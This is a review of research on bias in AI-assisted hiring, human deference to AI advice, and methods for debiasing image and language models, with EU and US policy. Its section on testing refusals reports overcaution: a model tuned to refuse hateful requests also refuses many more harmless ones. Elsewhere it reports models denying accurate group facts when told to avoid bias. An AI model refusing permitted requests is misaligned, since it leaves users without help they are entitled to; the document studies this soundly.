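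The researchers used this data to train two kinds of AI to predict an applicant's performance. The "generic" AI took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI used only age, education, income and an interview score. 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose between two applicants 12 times, with either advice from one of the AIs or no advice. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had performed. The researchers told those advised by the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

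The professionals made little use of either AI. Even when an applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, against 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one.

Even this weak influence changed whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they favoured women over otherwise similar men. The fair AI removed that preference, and the generic AI turned it into a preference for men. The generic AI also pushed their choices against Italians, while the fair AI didn't reduce bias by nationality.

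*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, European Commission, 2025) concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim, because the generic AI's bias affected the final choices despite the warning. But the professionals also reduced the effect of that bias by ignoring most of the AI's advice, and they ignored the fair AI's advice just as much.

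Several features of the study could explain why the professionals followed the advice so much less than Wilson's participants did. The applicants differed in age, education, income and interview score, so the professionals had other reasons to prefer one. Before choosing, they also had to state which characteristics they valued, and the researchers showed them a summary of their answers, which may have encouraged them to stick to their own criteria.

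### When advice fits the reviewer's views

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own. This can happen without selective adherence, because people who already share the AI's preferences will agree with it more often even if its advice influences everyone equally. Suppose that, without advice, one decider chooses the man in 55 of 100 pairs and another chooses him in 45. If advice to choose the man adds 5 to each number, they will agree with the AI 60 and 50 times. Under selective adherence, the advice might add 8 for the first decider and only 2 for the second.

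The professionals' preferences affected their choices, but the experiment's own figures better fit an effect of the same size with the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. This also counts against a worry raised by Gaudeul and colleagues, that biased people might use a fair AI's grades as a starting point for discriminating more precisely.

*‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) describes a study in which Dutch police officers received recommendations from a realistic mock system for predictive policing. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional judgement, and explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. The same difficulty arises here, because officers who follow advice they already agree with may simply be acting on their own judgement. Either way, such officers can catch a faulty recommendation, but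 a fair system will do little to correct their existing biases.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, whom Gaudeul and colleagues cite, tested more directly whether people defer more to algorithms than to human experts. They gave participants a prediction of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence, telling some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert.

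Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. They did this whether the prediction came from the expert or the algorithm, so selective adherence seems to apply to advice in general. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no such pattern in a later study of Dutch civil servants, run soon after a scandal over an algorithm that had discriminated against families claiming childcare benefits. They suggest the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination.

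Strong preferences can also bias people's choices even when an AI's output is deliberately balanced. Kaya and Bogers describe an experiment by Peng and colleagues in which people chose from lists with equal numbers of men and women. The balanced lists reduced gender bias in some professions, but bias persisted in others where people strongly preferred one gender.

### Picking up a bias from AI

These studies all measure what people do with a particular piece of advice. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested whether a biased AI also changes the judgements people make before they see its advice.

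In one experiment, participants saw a set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were sadder, but the first group of participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on these answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as "more sad".

The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with 3% switched toward "more sad", its bias stayed at 3 points. When they trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", it gave that answer every time. If the faces don't help predict the label, always giving the more common answer is right most often.

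A new group then did the task with the network. On each trial they answered, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Before seeing the network's answer, they chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time at the start, 56.3% on average and 61.4% in the last block of trials. They had learned the network's bias and were applying it to new faces.

Other groups saw answers from people, or were misinformed about where the answers came from. Each group had 50 participants.

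| Who gave the answers | Who participants thought gave them | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Average increase in "more sad" first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| AI | A person | 17% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| People | People | 11% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

People deferred to an answer at least about twice as often when they thought it came from an AI. How much more biased they became depended both on that belief and on the answers, which were more biased when they actually came from the AI.

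In another task, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 percentage points shifted their estimates by only about 2 points, or 5 in a longer follow-up. An accurate algorithm improved their estimates to a similar extent. But participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, so they underestimated the effect of the biased one.

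Glickman and Sharot also asked Stable Diffusion for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed White men. Before seeing these images, 100 participants repeatedly looked at six real faces (a man and a woman from each of three racial groups) and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the White man 32% of the time, about twice the one in six expected by chance. After seeing the generated images, they chose him significantly more often. Seeing abstract patterns instead had no such effect.

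The comparison with abstract patterns shows that the pictures changed participants' answers. It does not show that AI-generated pictures have more influence than ordinary photographs with the same skew. Participants judged who was likely to hold the job, not who should get it. But in Alvero and colleagues' hiring simulation, people who had seen attractive AI-generated faces advanced fewer real candidates, which suggests that such exposure can also affect decisions.

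Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that these influences form a loop, in which biased output shapes human decisions, which then shape the data for the next model. Glickman and Sharot measured one round of this loop, from people to a network and back to people, in a simple visual task. Jobindex may provide an example from ordinary work. Its AI learned from candidates' responses to recruiters, and Kaya and Bogers suspect that it picked up a bias from the years when recruiters still saw names and photos. But Jobindex didn't retrain the AI during the 27-month study, so the data can't show whether the bias would have grown with each round.

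### Judging a text by its label

Reviewers may also be biased about who or what made a piece of content. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) tested this with *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one incident on a bus in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write versions in 30 of these styles. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose whether Queneau's version (in English translation) or GPT-4's better matched the intended style.

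| Labels | People who chose the AI's text | Language models that chose the AI's text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| Difference between reversed and correct | 13.7 points | 34.3 points |

People slightly preferred the AI's texts when they didn't know who had written them. Labeling the texts correctly removed that preference, and falsely crediting the AI's texts to Queneau increased it.

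Queneau's fame may explain part of the human result. The labels named either him and his translator or GPT-4, so people may have favoured a published author as much as a human one. Haverals and Martin found a similar effect when they repeated the test with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but they ran that version only on language models.

The effect on language models matters because companies also use them to grade essays or screen job applications. The reasons the models gave often changed with the label. For example, one of the styles forbids the letter "e", but GPT-4's attempt contained nine. The models chose this attempt in 29% of comparisons when the labels were correct and in 64% when reversed labels credited it to Queneau, and GPT-4o mini praised it for leaving the letter out. People, by contrast, chose it less often when they thought Queneau had written it (18%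 compared with 39%), though each figure comes from just over 30 people.

In a larger test, 14 models compared texts written by each of the 14 with Queneau's. They chose the AI text 54.5% of the time without labels, 39.9% with correct labels and 65.7% when the labels were swapped. This helps reconcile the label effect with the finding, cited by Marin-Llobet and colleagues, that language models prefer text written by language models. A model can prefer the way AI writes and still mark down a text labelled as AI-written.

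### Could the penalty fall harder on some groups?

The Queneau experiment compares a human author with an AI. It can't show whether a woman who uses AI loses more credit than a man who does the same. Testing that takes four versions of the same piece of work, credited to a man or a woman, with or without a note that they used AI. The quantity of interest is

extra penalty for women = (women's rating without AI − women's rating with AI) − (men's rating without AI − men's rating with AI)

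Suppose the note lowers women's average rating from 80 to 70 and men's from 82 to 77. Women lose 10 points and men lose 5, so the extra penalty for women is 5 points. The 2-point gap between men and women without AI is ordinary gender bias, and a study that compared only the AI users would mix it with the extra penalty.

A penalty of equal size can also do unequal harm if reviewers suspect AI use more often in some people's work than in others'. Suppose reviewers take 10 points off any work they think an AI wrote, and they suspect 40% of the texts by one group but 20% of those by another. The first group loses an average of 4 points and the second 2, even if nobody in either group used AI. An experiment that tells every reviewer whether AI was used would not detect this, because the reviewers don't have to guess.

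### From the laboratory to the workplace

Researchers who simulate AI advice can control its bias exactly, but the biases they choose can be much larger than those of current systems. In Wilson's moderate condition, the AI favoured one group about three times as often as the other. When Gao and colleagues tested recent language models on job applications, most favoured Black names, by no more than 3 percentage points. If reviewers followed a model with a 3-point gap in 80% of decisions, the gap in outcomes would be about 2.4 points. This estimate is rough because the two studies measured bias differently and people may not respond to a subtle bias as they do to an obvious one.

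A small bias is also harder to correct. A recruiter who handles 100 applications can't distinguish a 3-point gap from chance. Gao and colleagues used thousands of pairs of applications per model to measure gaps of that size. So even a conscientious, unprejudiced reviewer may pass on a small bias, because no single decision looks wrong.

Experience could make recruiters better or worse at reviewing AI advice. Those who learn how their choices turned out may become better at spotting bad advice, but the professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed said that they lacked such feedback and wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI. They also said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Good advice may even make people less careful. Kaya and Bogers describe experiments by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced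 ones when they had a high-quality AI to rely on.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns choices between people, and reviewing generated text may be harder. In the hiring experiments, reviewers could check the recommendation against the CVs. In Rickman's study, Gemma's summaries of case notes tended to leave out women's health conditions, and a care manager who read only the summary would have no way to notice.

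## Can the skew be reduced without causing another harm?

Developers can try to correct a skew by changing the training data, the model or the prompt, or by having people correct it when they review the output. Most of these remedies work to some degree, but they can also spoil pictures, falsify history or overcorrect.

Overcorrecting a skew can leave the output further from the facts than the original skew did. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025), OpenAI's image generator drew women in 78% of its pictures of a CEO, while the other three models drew men in 98 to 100%. Women hold about 31% of chief executive posts in the United States, so OpenAI's model overstated their share by 47 points, while a model that drew only men understated it by 31. OpenAI's model was closer to an equal split, missing it by 28 points, compared with 50 for a model that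 drew only men. OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about the model to show whether a deliberate correction caused this.

### Rebalancing the training data

For *CLIP the Bias*, the largest test of rebalancing, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 versions of CLIP, the model that matches pictures with text, and varied how much of the training used balanced data. They distinguished two kinds of imbalance. Representation bias is the gap between a group's share of the data and a target share. Association bias is a difference in how often something, such as an occupation, appears with each group. A dataset with equal numbers of men and women has no representation bias if the target is equal shares, but it has a strong association bias if all its pilots are men.

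Representation bias in the model depended mostly on the data used at the end of training, and using balanced data for the final 10% was enough to reduce it substantially. Association bias faded only gradually as the model trained longer on balanced data, so a developer can't remove it with a short final round of training.

The researchers also tried to break indirect links. A model may associate pilots with men because cockpits look like machinery and machinery appears with men elsewhere. Removing such links reduced representation bias but worsened association bias, probably because the balancing program couldn't satisfy so many conditions at once. Balancing also tended to make the models better at classifying pictures and worse at matching pictures with captions, though cleaner data and a newer design seemed to prevent that decline. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing helps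 but doesn't guarantee fair behaviour in later uses.

For text, *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* tests several ways of changing the data before training. The researchers added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word, which made the dataset 59% larger. The model learned more slowly at first but ended close to its usual performance, with clearly less bias on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. When they duplicated random sentences instead, learning slowed just as much but bias fell only a little, so the swapping caused most of the drop in bias.

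A second method, which used a language model to randomly change references to race and gender in the text, reduced bias further and slightly improved performance. Deleting toxic sentences also reduced bias but slightly reduced performance. Having Llama 3.3 rewrite those sentences politely had surprisingly little effect on bias, perhaps because the rewriting introduced Llama's own biases.

These results come from small models. A program that swaps the gender in every gendered sentence will also produce false statements, such as that a woman became pope in 1978. The study's performance tests cover grammar and basic knowledge of the world, so they would probably miss such errors.

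### Why the right share in the data isn't enough

Giving the training data the desired mix doesn't give the output that mix, and according to Biderman and colleagues no current training method does.

In the invented mechanics example, women made up 200 of the 1,000 training pictures, but only 64 of the 624 whose captions didn't mention gender. Raising women's share of all the pictures to 40% would take another 333 pictures of women. If the new captions all say "female mechanic", women will still make up about 10% of the pictures with neutral captions, and about 10% of the pictures the model generates when asked for "a mechanic".

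Leaving gender out of the new captions raises the neutral share to about 41%, but guidance can then undo much of the gain. Under the idealised formula, with w = 2 and equal shares when there is no prompt, 41% in the data becomes 26% in the output. Indirect associations and later tuning can also change the result.

A developer could train a model, measure its output, adjust the data and repeat, but each round requires another training run. The share of data needed would also vary with the profession and the guidance scale.

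### Correcting the model

Adjusting a finished model until its output has the desired mix takes fewer resources. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues did this in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) by rewarding sets of pictures. The model draws several pictures for each prompt, and a program scores how clearly each picture shows each group. Only the highest-scoring picture for each group counts, so a second picture of a White man adds little to the set's score, while the first picture of an Asian woman adds a lot.

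If every picture clearly belongs to one group, the expected score for a set of k pictures is

sum over all groups of [1 − (1 − q)^k]

where q is a group's share of the output. With two groups and four pictures, a 90/10 split scores 1.34 and an even split 1.88, so training pushes the model toward equal shares. With one picture at a time, every split scores 1 and the model has no reason to change.

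The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 200 occupations held out of training. The balance score is 1 when five racial groups appear equally often and 0 when only one appears. The last column measures how well the pictures match the prompt.

| Method | Racial balance | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.494 | 0.222 |
| FairImagen (edits the prompt's internal values) | 0.516 | 0.152 |
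| Weak Guidance | 0.738 | 0.156 |
| Rewarding sets of pictures | 0.771 | 0.225 |

Unlike the two rival methods, the new one didn't reduce how well the pictures matched the prompt. Its improvement was smaller on another model, FLUX.1-dev. The score also pools all occupations, so opposite skews can cancel out.

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2025), in *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair*, report 41% less disparity between groups after adding a penalty during training, though in an older type of generator. The penalty grows with the difference between generated and real training pictures, so it can counter amplification, but it does not penalize the model for reproducing a skew already in the data.

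### Steering each picture

*EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts its internal values while it generates an image. Beforehand, the method compares those values for contrasting prompts to find one direction that corresponds to "male" and another to "female". When a user asks for a picture, the software checks at the first step how strongly the values point in either direction. If the signal is above a threshold, the software changes nothing. The threshold is halfway between the average for neutral prompts and the average for prompts that state a gender. Otherwise, the software removes the gender signal, picks a gender at random, and adds that gender's direction at the strength typical of prompts that name it.

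This cut the average gap from equal shares by up to 87% across four models, with little effect on picture quality. The threshold keeps "a male nurse" male, but it may work less well for "a pope" because that prompt doesn't state a gender. The model associates both popes and chief executives with men, and the strength of each association doesn't show which one reflects a fact about the world.

Longer prompts cause more problems. Li and colleagues found that adding a pink hat to a prompt can change the gender skew of an occupation, then tested four correction methods on prompts with such additions. The ideal scores are 0 for skew and 1 for match.

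| Method | Gender skew | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| SelfDisc | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| DGDebias | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| FairQueue | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Their own method | 0.04 | 0.62 |

SelfDisc barely reduced the skew, and DGDebias made it slightly worse. FairQueue almost eliminated it but damaged the pictures, even for simple prompts. For nurse prompts with no clothing added, the pictures' match with the prompt fell from 0.67 to 0.12. The researchers' own method removes the gender component from words such as "pink" and "hat", then adds some of it back as needed during image generation. The method's advantage may be somewhat overstated, because CLIP both helps guide it and measures the remaining skew.

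### Adding diversity only where the prompt leaves identity open

The simplest remedy is to add words to the user's prompt, as OpenAI did with DALL-E 2. Whether this helps depends on the prompt. Suppose a system makes half of all the people it draws women. If it would otherwise draw 80 men in 100 pictures of a doctor, the quota reduces that to 50, which meets the developer's target of equal shares for doctors. But if a user asks for the 56 signers of the US Declaration of Independence, all of whom were men, the same quota makes 28 of them women.

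| Prompt | Men without the quota | Men with the quota | Correct number |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A doctor", 100 pictures | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| The 56 signers | 56 | 28 | 56 |

A quota requiring half of the people shown to be women corrects the shortage of women in images of doctors, but it also replaces half of the signers in an image of a historical signing with women who weren't there. A context-sensitive rule applies the quota only if the user hasn't stated a gender and the people mentioned in the prompt could be either men or women.

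Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured this kind of error with 756 groups of participants in historical events. They had DALL-E 3 draw each group with and without an instruction to show diversity. For each of seven racial categories, they checked whether the picture correctly included it or left it out. The two instructions they tried lowered accuracy from 65% to between 56% and 57%. When they added facts from Wikipedia about who had taken part, accuracy rose to 69%.

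DALL-E 3 made many errors even without a diversity instruction, though some may be mistakes by the program that labelled the faces. Adding facts corrected more errors than the instruction had introduced. But all the prompts were historical, so the test can't show whether the method still produces a varied set of doctors when the prompt isn't historical.

Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, tested both kinds of prompt. Their set has 20 that leave gender and race open, such as "farmer", and 40 that determine one of them, such as "pope" or "samurai". They score the groups that appear against the groups that should:

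precision = correct groups shown / all groups shown

recall = correct groups shown / all groups that should appear

If a model draws only male farmers, its precision for gender is 1 and its recall is 0.5. If it draws both male and female popes, its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1.

Most image models had high precision and low recall. Adobe's Firefly had the highest recall but more often changed people whose identity the prompt had already settled. The best results came from Stable Diffusion 3.5 when a language model, Llama 3, rewrote the prompts. Llama judged several times which traits a prompt left open, and the majority answer determined what the software added. This method had higher precision and recall than both the unmodified model and Firefly.

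That is good evidence that a system can add variety without falsifying the past, but 60 prompts are few, and some of the answers are debatable. For "aristocrat", the listed answer is that every group should appear, but the right answer depends on which country and century the user has in mind. A yes-or-no decision also works badly for groups with rare exceptions. Nearly all surgeons in the American Civil War were men, but Mary Edwards Walker was a surgeon for the Union Army. A system using a quota would draw far too many women, while one that treated all the surgeons as men would leave her out.

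### Why "be unbiased" can backfire

Language models need the same ability to tell when group differences matter. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) tests it with 16,000 multiple-choice questions. The correct answer treats two groups differently in half of the questions and alike in the rest. One question is which headwear a shop with a no-hats rule may forbid employees to wear. The answer is a baseball cap, not a hijab, because US law requires employers to make reasonable allowance for religious practice.

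Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o had nearly perfect scores on older fairness tests, most of which a model can pass by ignoring group membership. They rarely scored above 0.75 on new questions that test whether a model recognises differences between groups. Instructions to avoid bias made three larger models worse at recognising these differences in nearly every test. Some models correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but denied it when instructed to avoid bias.

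Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, had models first decide whether group membership should matter in the situation, and then answer the question. In tests of ten models on four sets of questions, this method was the best at recognising differences in 28 of the 40 combinations. Some models made their mistake in the first step instead, wrongly deciding that the groups should be treated alike. Correcting that decision didn't always improve the final answer.

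A model could get a high score for recognising differences by always treating groups differently, so a high score isn't enough. The "correct" answers also contain value judgements. One is that there should be an effort to raise the share of Black Americans among university teachers. People who oppose such efforts would call that answer biased, and a model that scores better on this question has moved closer to one side of a political dispute.

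### Testing refusals group by group

Developers can find unequal refusals by changing only the group in a request, but this takes many requests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 86% and 81%, a tester needs about 860 requests per group. Khorramrouz and Levy used 800 per group, which was nearly enough.

Testers need harmless requests as well as hateful ones. Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests about a group, of which 100 are hateful, and refuses 80 of the hateful ones. The developer trains it to refuse 95, but its refusal rate for harmless requests rises from 5% to 20%. Testers who used only hateful requests would see 15 more refusals and conclude that the model had improved, but it would also refuse 1,485 more harmless requests.

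### Asking reviewers to judge first

Reviewers can record their own decision before they see the AI's suggestion. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, an AI that always favoured White candidates raised how often participants chose mostly White candidates for well-paid jobs from 49% to 90%. If participants had answered first and then changed their answer in about a third of disagreements with the AI, as Glickman and Sharot's participants did, the rate would have been about 66%. This estimate is rough because Glickman and Sharot's participants were judging faces rather than choosing job candidates.

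Recording both answers also helps an employer detect selective adherence. If reviewers switch to the AI's choice in 40% of disagreements when it recommends a White candidate but in only 20% when it recommends a Black one, the difference can't come from cases where they already agreed with the AI.

The protection from judging first may wear off as reviewers absorb the AI's bias into their first answers, so employers would need to compare some of the reviewers' decisions with those of people who haven't been working with the AI. Judging first also preserves reviewers' own biases, such as the preference for women that the fair AI removed in Gaudeul and colleagues' study.

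Requiring care managers to form a view before reading an AI summary also takes time, because they have to read the original notes, which the summary was meant to spare them.

### Who chooses the target?

None of these methods can determine the right mix. *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a method that can aim for any proportions, and demonstrates it with equal shares of men and women as well as with 70% men and 30% women.

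For some jobs, it makes little difference to a developer's next step whether the target is the makeup of the workforce or equal shares of men and women. Women make up 48% of US scientists, according to figures that Gupta and Brown cite, but 1 to 18% of the scientists drawn by four versions of Stable Diffusion, so either target would call for many more women. The choice matters much more for chief executives, where the two targets are 19 percentage points apart.

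Users could choose for themselves which traits the output shows. *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (Michelessa, 2025) presents a tool that generates a set of pictures, checks whether the set covers the traits the user asked for, and lets the user adjust it. Wang and colleagues point to Google Translate, which gives both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for a Turkish sentence that doesn't specify gender. Such tools make the choice visible, but a person who wants one quick picture will probably accept the default, which the developer still sets.

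### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of systems the Act classes as high-risk to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and to take suitable steps against them. These systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used, but the Act sets no numerical target. Developers may process sensitive information such as ethnicity when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias, under tight safeguards.

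An image generator isn't high-risk just because it draws every chief executive as a man. Since August 2025, makers of new general-purpose models have had to document how they look for bias in their training data, with exceptions for some open models. The requirement doesn't oblige them to make their models depict any particular mix of people.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias and can disregard or reverse the output. Organisations that use the systems must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Awareness may not be enough, since a warning didn't cancel the generic AI's influence in Gaudeul and colleagues' study. The Act doesn't require reviewers to form their own judgement before they see the AI's output.

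Under the 2024 text, these high-risk duties were to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, so employers can't rely on the original date. The Commission argued that companies couldn't comply properly before the technical standards were ready. Critics replied that a delay would leave job applicants unprotected while employers already use these systems.

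### The US order on "woke AI"

President Trump's order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, applies to language models that federal agencies buy. It requires them to be truthful, historically accurate and ideologically neutral, and to acknowledge uncertainty. Neutrality means that developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma.

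In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write both principles into their contracts. It also told them to ask suppliers for documents, such as usage policies and descriptions of the model, and for a way for users to report bad answers. Under the order, suppliers can meet the openness requirement by disclosing a model's instructions or evaluations, and agencies should avoid requiring its weights (the trained parameters) where feasible.

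Supporters can point to real failures, such as the pictures cited in the order that changed the race or sex of popes and the Founding Fathers. Wan and colleagues also confirmed through measurement that diversity instructions can make historical pictures less accurate. And a public agency has good reason to want to know which values a supplier has built in.

Critics, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, object that the government is using its buying power to impose its own views. The order lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts it associates with the dogma, although researchers study both. A supplier that fears losing a contract might stop trying to reduce bias altogether, leaving the skew from the training data in place.

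Historical accuracy is a workable standard for pictures of the signers of the Declaration of Independence, because records show who they were. It doesn't determine who should appear when someone asks for a picture of a doctor, and the order sets no baseline for that.
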